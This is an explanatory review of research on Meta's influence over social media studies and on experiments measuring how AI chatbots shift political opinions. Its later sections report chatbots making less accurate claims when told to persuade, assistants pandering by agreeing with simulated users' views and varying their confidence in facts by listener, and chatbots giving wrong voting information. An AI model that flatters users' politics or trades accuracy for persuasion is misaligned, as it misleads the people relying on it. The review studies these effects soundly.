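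Clegg's claim about other effects went beyond what three months of altered feeds could show. *Science* objected to it, and Wagner agreed. Clegg acknowledged that the questions were not fully settled and mentioned that people who saw no reshared posts knew less about the news. But he wrote that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence", and quoted Wagner on the null results without mentioning Wagner's conclusion about permission.

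Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out. Stroud and Tucker objected strongly, and the company waited. The academics also refused to meet Meta's public relations staff, which made it harder to coordinate with their co-authors at Meta.

Many headlines were close to Meta's version. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) quotes one from Politico reporting that Facebook "doesn't make people more partisan". When the deactivation study came out in 2024, Meta again said the findings showed little impact on key political attitudes, beliefs or behaviours. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the study's lead authors, told NBC News that it could not show "one way or the other" whether social media had been causing polarization over a decade. In a press release, he added that the team was not ruling out other ways the platforms might contribute over time.

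Gentzkow and Meta described the same estimates, but Gentzkow limited the conclusion to what can be learned from a few weeks away from Facebook, and Meta omitted that limit. Someone who read only Meta's statements would have learned the correct direction of the results but greatly overestimated how conclusive they were.

### The exchange in PNAS

In *Our changing information ecosystem for science and why it matters*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in June 2025, Krause, Freiling and Scheufele argued that platforms prevent researchers from producing reliable data, and gave studies of echo chambers and filter bubbles as an example. In the University of Utah's *‘The elephant in the room’ for science communication*, Freiling asked whether researchers were finding true results or "what platforms wants us to find". All three want researchers to stop handing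 core tasks to companies. A company that selects the data for a study of misinformation, for instance, may apply its own definition of misinformation.

Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, two of the 17 academics in the 2020 project, objected that November in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025). They agree that corporations have too much power over access to data, and note that they have long said so. But they strongly reject the charge that the project gave industry partners "control over the coding of variables". They also reject the suggestion that their research was part of an effort by platforms to absolve themselves of responsibility for harm.

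*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* mainly argues that relying on the company's classifiers, concepts and categories makes findings harder to replicate, and that reviewers cannot properly judge a paper that doesn't disclose this reliance. It also criticizes the original publications because none of them explicitly mentioned the emergency changes to the feed.

Saying that Meta controlled the coding of variables overstates its role, because academics reviewed and approved its processing code. But one of the most important variables, each user's political leaning, came from an internal Facebook classifier. Nyhan and colleagues disclosed this in their paper, so the charge of secrecy doesn't hold in that case, but outsiders still can't retrain the classifier or test it on other data.

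Errors in such a classifier can make echo chambers look weaker than they are. Suppose 70 percent of the posts a user sees come from like-minded sources and 30 percent from the other side, and the classifier puts 15 percent of sources on the wrong side at random. The measured like-minded share would be 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15, or 64 percent. This figure would be too low even if the code ran perfectly and every academic behaved honestly. Nobody has shown that Facebook's classifier had errors this large, but the critics argue that outsiders have no good way to find out.

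Freiling was more generous to the academics in a later article with Raffael Heiss, *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026). They say they are not criticising the 2020 researchers, who took steps to limit Meta's influence. They object to a system in which only the company can supply the data.

### How influence can work without fraud

A company can change the findings in the scientific literature without falsifying anything, by supporting honest researchers whose usual methods tend to produce convenient results. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection.

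Suppose 20 laboratories study whether a platform causes harm. Ten run short experiments, 20 percent of which find harm. The other ten follow people for years, and 60 percent of their studies find harm. If each laboratory publishes one study, 8 of the 20 studies will report harm, or 40 percent. If the company that owns the platform gives the first ten laboratories enough data and money to publish three studies each, they will publish 30, of which 6 report harm. The other ten will still publish 10, of which 6 report harm. The share of studies reporting harm falls to 30 percent, although no researcher has changed a method or hidden a result.

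Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a case from medicine in which drug companies funded researchers whose methods tended to show that certain drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. Those researchers published more and became prominent in their field, which further increased the influence of their methods.

Companies can also influence which topics researchers study. Coca-Cola funded research on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity. The research may have been sound, but it drew attention away from sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a parallel in technology companies' support for studies of how to stop users from sharing false stories, because such studies treat users' behaviour, rather than the platform's design, as the problem.

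A study's design also affects its findings. Twitter (now X) tested whether notes written by users reduced the spread of misleading posts, but counted only sharing after a note appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. The effect would have been much smaller if measured over a post's whole life. Choices about statistical thresholds, such as the correction applied to the possible effect on Trump's vote, can similarly change what a study reports.

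Limits on data can make a finding impossible before the research starts. In a project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about teenagers' use of its platforms. The laboratories are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's internal research had found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. A laboratory without data on content could not discover this difference, however carefully it registered its plans. Companies can also withhold unwelcome internal results, which outsiders usually learn about only through leaks.

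The evidence that such influence distorts results is strongest in other industries. Heiss and Freiling cite a review of research on sugary drinks, obesity and diabetes in which most industry-sponsored studies found no effect, while nearly all independent ones found a link. They add that even small gifts can make researchers feel indebted to the giver, and that such influence can also affect randomised trials.

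No comparable review exists for social media. The deactivation experiment and the independent browser-extension study produced similar estimates for affective polarization, which gives little sign of distortion. This is a weak test because the treatments were different, but the similar results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Meta's involvement hid a large short-term effect.

### How common are ties to industry?

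In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues tried to measure how far the industry's connections extend. They collected 295 papers on social media by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, PNAS and four related journals, and searched public records for each author's links to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They counted a tie as disclosable if the author had received funding from one of these companies, worked there or collaborated with its employees within the journal's reporting period for competing interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at PNAS and five at *Science*.

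| Kind of tie | Share of the 295 papers |
| --- | --- |
| A company employee is among the authors | 8% |
| Authors declared a competing interest | 13% |
| A reader could identify a tie somewhere in the paper | 20% |
| At least one author had a disclosable tie | 49% |
| At least one author or editor had a disclosable tie | 66% |
| At least one author, editor or reviewer had a disclosable tie (estimate) | 80% |

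Authors often failed to report their ties. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 percent had at least one author with a disclosable tie. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of all the years in which authors had worked with or received money from a company, counting each company separately. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the others, counting citations, news coverage and policy documents.

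The 80 percent figure, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial saturation", is partly an extrapolation. They found that 194 papers had at least one author or editor with industry ties. Most reviewers of the other 101 papers were anonymous, so the team based its estimate on 82 named reviewers elsewhere in the collection, 29.9 percent of whom had disclosable ties. Assuming two reviewers per paper, they estimated the chance that at least one had a tie.

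A simple version of the calculation runs as follows:

1. The chance that neither reviewer has a tie is 0.701 × 0.701, or 49 percent, so the chance that at least one does is 51 percent.
2. Among 101 papers, that gives about 51 more with a tie.
3. Adding these to the 194 gives 245 papers, or 83 percent.

The published estimate is slightly lower, at 79.9 percent, with an interval from 74 to 85. The difference may come from the team's statistical model, which could assign a lower rate to reviewers of papers with no other ties. Both figures depend on the assumption that reviewers who agree to be named resemble those who do not, and the named reviewers come from only 49 papers.

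The definition of a tie is broad, so the 49 percent and 80 percent figures are both higher than they would be if only financial ties counted. Co-authorship with a company employee counts, and collaboration was the most common kind of tie. The 17 academics in the 2020 project took no money from Meta, but because they published with its employees in 2023, anything they publish in *Science* until 2028 will count as tied. A tie to one company also counts when the paper is about another company's platform.

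A paper was classified as having ties if even one author had one, so the share of papers with ties (49 percent) is much higher than the share of authors with ties (21 percent). If ties were distributed at random among the authors, a paper with four authors would have a 61 percent chance of including at least one with a tie (1 − 0.79⁴). The 49 percent figure therefore does not mean that companies back half of all social media researchers.

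The study may also have missed many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared editors' CVs with public records, they found only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor in the public records. Their search of authors' records could not detect most gifts, consulting work or shares. They have not released their dataset, because it would identify individuals, so outsiders can't check how they classified particular people. They disclose their own connections, including a 2018 Meta grant on which one was senior personnel and Microsoft's support for a research centre to which two belong.

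A tie shows that influence was possible, but the study did not test whether papers with ties reached different conclusions from those without. Ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. This fits the theory that companies draw attention towards users, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that companies may simply support people who were already studying those topics. The failure to disclose is a firmer finding, because the journals ask for ties to be disclosed and most of the affected papers did not disclose them.

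### The loss of other ways to get data

Researchers who wanted to avoid partnerships had fewer and fewer alternatives. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts and apps of New York University's Ad Observatory, which studied how political advertisers targeted users. Facebook said its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission justified this. According to Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project*, Facebook had also told a Princeton team that the settlement made its data contract non-negotiable, but later conceded to the team that it had no such legal obligation.

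X ended affordable academic access to the interface researchers had used to collect posts in bulk. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month. In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers who protested against the closure said that its replacement, the Meta Content Library, was available to fewer people and did less. Hendrix and Barrett note that Meta also said it had no plans to allow another wave of election research in 2024.

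The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to internal data. Early reviews cited by Heiss and Freiling found that many platforms interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without clear reasons.

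## What do experiments already show about AI assistants and beliefs?

Researchers need less help from companies to experiment on AI assistants than on social media. They can pay for access to the underlying model, put a chat window inside an online survey, and randomly vary the model's instructions. Several large experiments of this kind have measured people's opinions after a conversation. The results depend heavily on whether the model was arguing for a position, answering questions or agreeing with the user.

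### Assistants instructed to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for one side. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, opinions were on average 9.4 points closer to the model's side than in a control group that had no such conversation. GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points with a 200-word written message and by 10.5 points in conversation.

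People change their minds less readily about candidates than about issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports experiments run during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). In her *Science* commentary, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Lisa Argyle notes that effects on attitudes to candidates were less consistent than effects on issues, and several points smaller. Similarly, in the experiment on X's algorithm, people's opinions about current events shifted but their party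 loyalty did not.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues at Yale (2025) compared chatbots with the methods that campaigns already use. They tried to persuade 5,198 Americans that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

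Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least.

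| Study | Comparison | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale | 36–42% of the effect after one month (GPT-4o) |
| Lin and colleagues | Chatbots for opposing candidates | 3.9 points on a 0–100 scale (likely Trump voters, towards Harris) | About a third after more than a month |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Unrelated video | About 13 percentage points more supporters | About 5 points after five weeks |
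| Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026 | Unrelated video or blank page | 20.3 percentage points more supporters on immigration, 13.6 more opponents on the minimum wage | None reported |

In this table, "points" are movements along a scale in the upper two rows and changes in the share of people who take a side in the lower two. Someone who moves from 48 to 52 has moved 4 points on the scale but may count as a new supporter. Converting to standard deviations makes the results more similar. If ratings have an s.d. of 25, a shift of 9.4 points is 0.38 s.d. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a shift of 20.3 percentage points is 0.41 s.d. Both shifts are more than ten times the estimated change in affective polarization among people who left Facebook, although a view on tuition fees is probably much easier to change than a feeling about the other party.

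### What makes a model persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The instruction to focus on facts also made the models less accurate. Under it, 62 percent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The inaccuracy does not seem to have caused the added persuasion, because a model explicitly told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

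This finding matters for ordinary use because assistants also make many factual claims when nobody has told them to persuade. But it has not held across models. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instruction and found no overall advantage. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In their transcripts, citing sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion, while suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had a strong one. Persuasion may have led to the suggestion rather than resulted from it, because a model is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already starting to agree.

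### How long one conversation lasts

The follow-up surveys measure how fast an influence fades, which was missing from the debate about the 2020 experiments. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion every week, 36 to 42 percent remaining after a month implies a half-life of about three weeks. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the effect on an index of three immigration questions fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale over five weeks, which implies a half-life of about six weeks.

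With half-lives this short, slow accumulation would be a manageable problem. Under the model used earlier for social media, people who began using an assistant steadily would reach between 78 and 95 percent of the lasting effect within three months. However, a single follow-up can't show whether the effect keeps fading. Half of it might disappear in a few days and the rest might last for years. Part of the initial shift may also not have been a change in belief, because some participants give the answer they think the researchers want.

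In other cases, the effects do not last. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that one session with a chatbot that contradicted partisans' expectations had short-term effects, but that these had disappeared by a follow-up more than two weeks later. The effects of repeated use might also fade differently from those of one conversation, because reminders strengthen a belief or because people tire of hearing the same argument.

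### Assistants answering ordinary questions

Most people who ask an assistant about politics want information, and the assistant has no instruction to change their minds. The AI Security Institute's trials come closest to this situation. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the main trial, in which 1,147 British participants each researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others used a search engine. Everyone rated true and false statements on all four topics before and after the research, so the two topics they had not researched served as a comparison.

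Using a chatbot or search to do research increased people's belief in true statements relative to false ones by 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) on the scale used in the statistical analysis. The effect differed by 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) between chatbots and search. Chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on the task, and search users spent about 20.

The title's claim that chatbots work "as effectively" as search is stronger than these numbers support. The difference could be as large as 0.13 in the chatbots' favour, which is half the effect of doing any research at all, or 0.09 in favour of search, which is a third of it. Luettgau and colleagues defined a range of negligible differences in advance and write that their interval encloses it, but an equivalence test requires the range to enclose the interval. The trial gives good evidence that chatbots did not make people much worse informed, but it does not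 show that the two methods are equally effective. One of the authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

The trial also shows that a chatbot's measured effect depends on what it is compared with. Participants moved towards progressive views on the topics they researched, by about the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine. The chatbots therefore had a clear effect on political opinion compared with doing no research, but no detectable effect compared with search. The search comparison has since changed, because search engines now put AI-written summaries at the top of their results.

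*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) used Wikipedia as its comparison. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about two events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. They then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, which the researchers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

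| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 s.d. |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal perspective | 3.67 | +0.28 s.d. |
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative perspective | 3.36 | −0.13 s.d. |

All the summaries were factually accurate, so the differences must have come from emphasis and wording. An audit that checked only for factual errors would not have detected these differences.

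The default result matters most for ordinary use, but it is fragile. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 478 people, and the formula from the first section gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.18 s.d. The estimate of 0.14 is below that, so chance may well have inflated it. Shu and colleagues also found no significant effect of the default summaries among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. That alone would mean little, because each subgroup is small, but a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect in any of the three, which is hard to reconcile with an effect in the whole sample. The study is best read as a reason to suspect that accurate text has a slight effect. Its participants also read a passage chosen for them and asked no questions.

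### Assistants agreeing with the user

An assistant could affect beliefs by telling each user that they are right, which developers call sycophancy. This would make users surer of what they already think, the pattern that Rafael Batista described to NPR, rather than push everyone in one direction.

Luettgau and colleagues ran a second trial, with 1,711 people, to test whether an assistant's instructions affect what people learn from it. Some participants used ordinary GPT-4o, some used a version instructed to support whatever the user already believed, and some used a version instructed to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither set of instructions made a detectable difference to what people learned (combined estimate 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12).

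This result looks reassuring, but it seems to contradict the persuasion experiments, where similar instructions moved opinions by about 10 points. The results probably differ because the studies measured different outcomes. Luettgau and colleagues measured whether people came to believe true statements more and false ones less. If a model argues for one side with half of the participants and for the other side with the rest, their opinions can move in opposite directions without changing the average on this measure.

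The trial's measure of extremism has a similar gap. It counted how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale, from one side of an issue to the other. Suppose 100 people lean slightly left, 100 lean slightly right, and a sycophantic assistant moves each of them one point further from the midpoint. The group becomes much more divided, but the average opinion stays the same and nobody crosses the midpoint, so the measure would record no change. The trial therefore gives some evidence that a sycophantic assistant doesn't leave people worse informed, but little evidence about whether it makes them more extreme.

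In ordinary use, people can also choose an assistant that suits them. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* acknowledges that committed partisans may be unlikely to seek out a chatbot that challenges them. They don't have that reason to avoid an assistant that agrees with them, and they may keep coming back to it. An experiment that assigns everyone one conversation with each kind of assistant would miss this difference in use, even if it measured extremity well.

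### Why a survey conversation differs from ordinary use

Political advertisements can affect opinions much more in a survey than in daily life. In the experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, one advertisement raised support for a policy by 13.5 percentage points, or about 0.27 s.d. if opinion was evenly split. The 2020 experiment that removed political advertisements from Facebook feeds ruled out effects above 0.043 s.d. on most of its main outcomes. The comparison is rough, because many of those advertisements only asked for donations and the study didn't measure support for a policy that a particular advertisement had promoted. But it would be surprising if advertisements affected people scrolling past them nearly as much as people shown them in a survey.

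Conversations may lose some of their effect outside experiments for the same reasons. The researchers paid people to take part, chose the topic, and asked about it minutes later. Hackenburg and colleagues also turned away anyone who failed a short writing test. They doubt that people with other things to do would keep up long, fact-filled political discussions outside a survey. Someone who asks an assistant about an immigration rule, for example, may stop after reading two sentences.

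Other differences could make the survey estimates too low. Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, whereas people using an assistant at home don't expect an argument. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent (37 to 60).

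The true reduction may be smaller than the headline percentage suggests. Without the warning, opinions moved by 8.42 points, and the warning reduced that change by 2.06 points, or about a quarter. The percentage and point averages weight the topics differently, and opinions moved far more on some topics than on others. By either measure, a warning of a few sentences substantially reduced the change in opinions. A consent form that mentions persuasion could do the same, as could a news story about biased chatbots that appears during a study.

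The models also change too fast for any estimate to stay current. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart. The later one moved opinions 3.5 points more and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower, although both had the same name and about the same size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet did no better than human campaigners in the 2025 study, but later that year their successor beat a campaign advertisement. Companies have since replaced nearly all the models in these experiments, so the results describe products that most people no longer use.

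### Adjusting for reach

Chen and colleagues proposed a way to estimate real-world effects from survey results. They drew on an old distinction in political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments measure acceptance among people who are guaranteed to receive the message. A campaign has to pay to get people's attention, so the researchers included that expense when they calculated the cost per person persuaded.

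For the human video, the calculation runs as follows:

1. About five weeks after the survey, the video had raised support by 5 percentage points.
2. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would survive if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. The median answer was 14 percent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60. Chen and colleagues used 1 percent, which leaves an effect of 0.05 points.
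3. Campaign practitioners put the cost of such advertisements at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives $100 per person persuaded.

For the chatbot, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to it. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Including 5 cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. Assuming that each one also had an effect of 5 points, the cost per person persuaded is $3.68 / 0.05, or $74. Offering people a dollar to talk reduced this to $53. Recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, reduced it to $48. A later version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives a range of $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

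The chatbot looks cheaper, but only because the two sides of the comparison got different treatment. Chen and colleagues kept 1 percent of the video's survey effect and 100 percent of the chatbot's. They acknowledge this, and add that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid survey participants did. The conclusion changes completely under other assumptions:

| Share of the video's effect that survives | Share of the chatbot's effect that survives | Cost per person persuaded, video | Cost per person persuaded, chatbot |
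| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (Chen and colleagues) | 100% (Chen and colleagues) | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| 1% | 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

A view of the video costs 5 cents and a conversation with the chatbot costs $2.39 to $3.68, or 48 to 74 times as much. If the two are equally persuasive in a survey, the chatbot is more cost-effective only if it keeps a share of its effect at least 48 times as large as the share the video keeps. The newer models were more persuasive than advertisements, by a factor of about 1.5 on immigration and 2.3 on the minimum wage, but that offsets little of the difference in cost.

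Campaigns are also limited by how few people choose to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the version of the Meta advertisement that offered a dollar, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. A 5-point effect on those 73 people averages out to 0.044 points across everyone who saw the advertisement, almost the same as the discounted effect of the video. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not pose a much greater threat of mass persuasion than existing campaign methods.

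That conclusion applies to a campaign that must find an audience for its chatbot, but the company behind a popular assistant already has one. The same logic can still give a rough estimate of the possible effect. Up to 13 percent of eligible British voters used chatbots for election information in 2024. If conversations shifted support among all of these voters by 5 points in the same direction, support in the whole electorate would shift by 0.65 points. Counting only 14 percent of the effect reduces this to 0.09 points, and the experts' full range of 1 to 60 percent gives a shift of between less than 0.01 and 0.39 points.

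Most of the uncertainty comes from a number based on 12 people's guesses about YouTube advertisements. A conversation that someone starts because they want an answer may keep much more of its survey effect than an advertisement would. On the other hand, ordinary assistants aren't instructed to push everyone in the same direction. The calculation also assumes that each person has only one conversation, whereas regular users may have hundreds.

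### Will assistants mostly reinforce existing habits?

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that fears about AI's effect on public opinion will probably prove exaggerated. They expect AI to reinforce people's existing patterns of exposure and behaviour more than it transforms them. They also expect most people to keep following little political news, and lasting, large-scale changes in opinion to remain difficult to achieve. They are more concerned that AI makes it easier for groups with few resources to monitor people and produce content, and that governments that control its development could build their preferred narratives into it.

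Evidence from social media supports the point about exposure, since politics was a small part of most people's Facebook feeds in 2020. Assistants might expose uninterested people to even less politics, because a feed can show them political posts they never asked for, while an assistant mostly responds to questions. The Reuters Institute's finding that chatbots attract mainly people who already follow the news is consistent with this.

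The Reuters Institute's surveys show weekly use of chatbots for news rising, though from a low level. In Luettgau and colleagues' survey after the 2024 British election, 32 percent of chatbot users had researched politics or current affairs with one, about the same share as had used one for work or education. People who avoid political news can also encounter policy when they ask a chatbot practical questions, such as those about visas. Chen, Kalla and Le worry that people will come to treat AI systems as authorities on political questions, and that someone who gained control of such a system could then exploit their trust.

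The persuasion experiments address only part of this disagreement. They weaken the claim that opinions are hard to change durably, because in several of them a third or more of the effect of one short conversation remained a month later. They don't test the claim about scale, because the researchers recruited the participants. People's own accounts don't settle the disagreement either. In the British survey, 47 percent of those who had used chatbots for politics said that it had influenced their perspective, but people judge such influence poorly. Chen and colleagues point out that how persuasive a message seems is rarely related to how much it changes minds.

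Strengthening the beliefs people already hold would also be an effect. If assistants tend to agree with people who already follow politics, the public could grow more divided even if the sceptics are right about exposure.

To choose between these accounts, researchers would have to randomly assign people to weeks or months of ordinary use and then measure their political beliefs. Each experiment above involved a single sitting, and the five-week follow-ups measured only how much of one conversation's effect remained. Luettgau and colleagues wrote in 2025 that field data linking chatbot use to attitudes and behaviour were "extremely sparse". No trial of longer use that measured political beliefs seems to have been published since, although one may exist because papers in this field appear so quickly.

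## How can outside researchers find out what assistants tell people?

An experiment can show whether an assistant changed people's beliefs. To explain why, or to predict what the next version will do, researchers also need to know what the assistant told people. Only the companies have anything close to a full record of that. Metaxa and Engler explain why outsiders have more trouble reconstructing an assistant's answers than finding posts on a feed.

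One difficulty is that a model picks its words partly at random, so two people who type the same question at the same moment can get different answers. Metaxa and Engler's preliminary research suggests repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. If an assistant refuses a question 30 percent of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats could still easily be off by 20 percentage points. Testing five assistants on 400 topics every week, with 20 repeats of each prompt, would take about 2 million prompts a year.

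Some answers disappear, such as those in a ChatGPT conversation held without logging in. Researchers can't recover them by asking the same questions later, because the model, its default instructions or the websites it consults may have changed.

Filters and other software around the model also affect what users see, and a phone may run a smaller model than the one in the company's data centre. Since 2024, ChatGPT has been able to remember facts about a user from earlier conversations, and most of its competitors have added similar features. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, warn that assistants that infer who their users are could create an echo chamber. When a researcher tests an assistant with a new account, the assistant has no earlier conversations to draw on.

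### Asking the same questions for months

Researchers who can't look into the past can start keeping a record now. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe a system called AI Watchman that does this for refusals:

1. The researchers chose 421 topics, most of them from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, and matched them to 3,121 Wikipedia pages.
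2. Every two weeks, the system sends the text of each page to models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with an instruction to repeat it.
3. It searches the replies for error codes and for phrases such as "I can't repeat", and counts these as refusals.
4. A public website plots the refusal rate for each group of topics over time.

The models refused between 1.2 and 3.9 percent of the pages. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more content related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing content about abortion medication while Texas legislators were passing a bill to restrict it. Metaxa and Engler report that the refusals soon returned to their earlier level. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have changed a policy without announcing it, but the data cannot confirm this.

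Some of these refusals have little to do with politics. In the first round, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason for 103 of its 166 refusals. Some topic groups are also small. The criminal justice group has 40 pages, so one extra refusal raises its rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a sudden jump may be due to chance. A more basic problem is that few people ask an assistant to repeat an encyclopedia article. A model could repeat every page on immigration and still give slanted answers to questions about it.

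A record like this would still have been useful in 2020, when outsiders could not tell exactly when Meta introduced most of its emergency changes. Researchers running an experiment on an assistant could send it the same questions every day to find out roughly when its behaviour changed. They would need to use questions closer to the ones people ask and repeat each one several times.

### Simulated users with different politics

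AI Watchman sends every question as the same anonymous user, but assistants adjust to the person they are talking to. According to Fortune (2025), MIT researchers who studied 16 million election-related answers concluded that models can be sensitive to steering. Researchers can study this in longer conversations by having another AI model play the user.

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) used a DeepSeek model to play five characters, ranging from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive. Each character had a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. The characters discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, arguing for their views but never stating their ideology. The researchers repeated the conversations 100 times with the same instructions.

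According to the abstract of *AI Pandering*, both assistants moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, most strongly with the extreme characters. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, depending on the character.

The differences in confidence are the strongest of these results, because an assistant that sounds surer of a fact with one character than with another is responding to the listener. Agreement alone may not show this, since some of the characters held well-supported views. The centrist, for example, believed that vaccines are broadly safe, and an assistant that agreed would be right.

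The results are weaker evidence of how often this happens to real people. Bisbee and colleagues instructed the characters to persuade the assistant, and to end the conversation once they had succeeded or decided they never would. Someone who asks when early voting starts gives an assistant much less to agree with. The characters also judged whether they had convinced the assistant, so one measure of agreement depends on the DeepSeek model's assessment.

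### Testing the model or the product people use

Most large audits use the developer interface (API) rather than the assistant's app or website. Through the API, a program can send thousands of questions directly to the company's model for a fee, but the model may lack the filters, default instructions and other software that the public product adds. Dai and colleagues could not query ChatGPT itself this way, so they approximated it by combining the model's replies with the results of a separate OpenAI filter.

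Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported on the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the findings. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

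Anthropic objected that part of the test had used the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the developer interface and the website and found them comparable. Whether this is enough to resolve the objection depends on how many questions it compared. With 100 questions asked through each interface and an error rate of one in three, the margin of error for the difference would be about 13 percentage points. If Claude were wrong 33 percent of the time through one interface and 22 percent through the other, the comparison would probably miss the difference.

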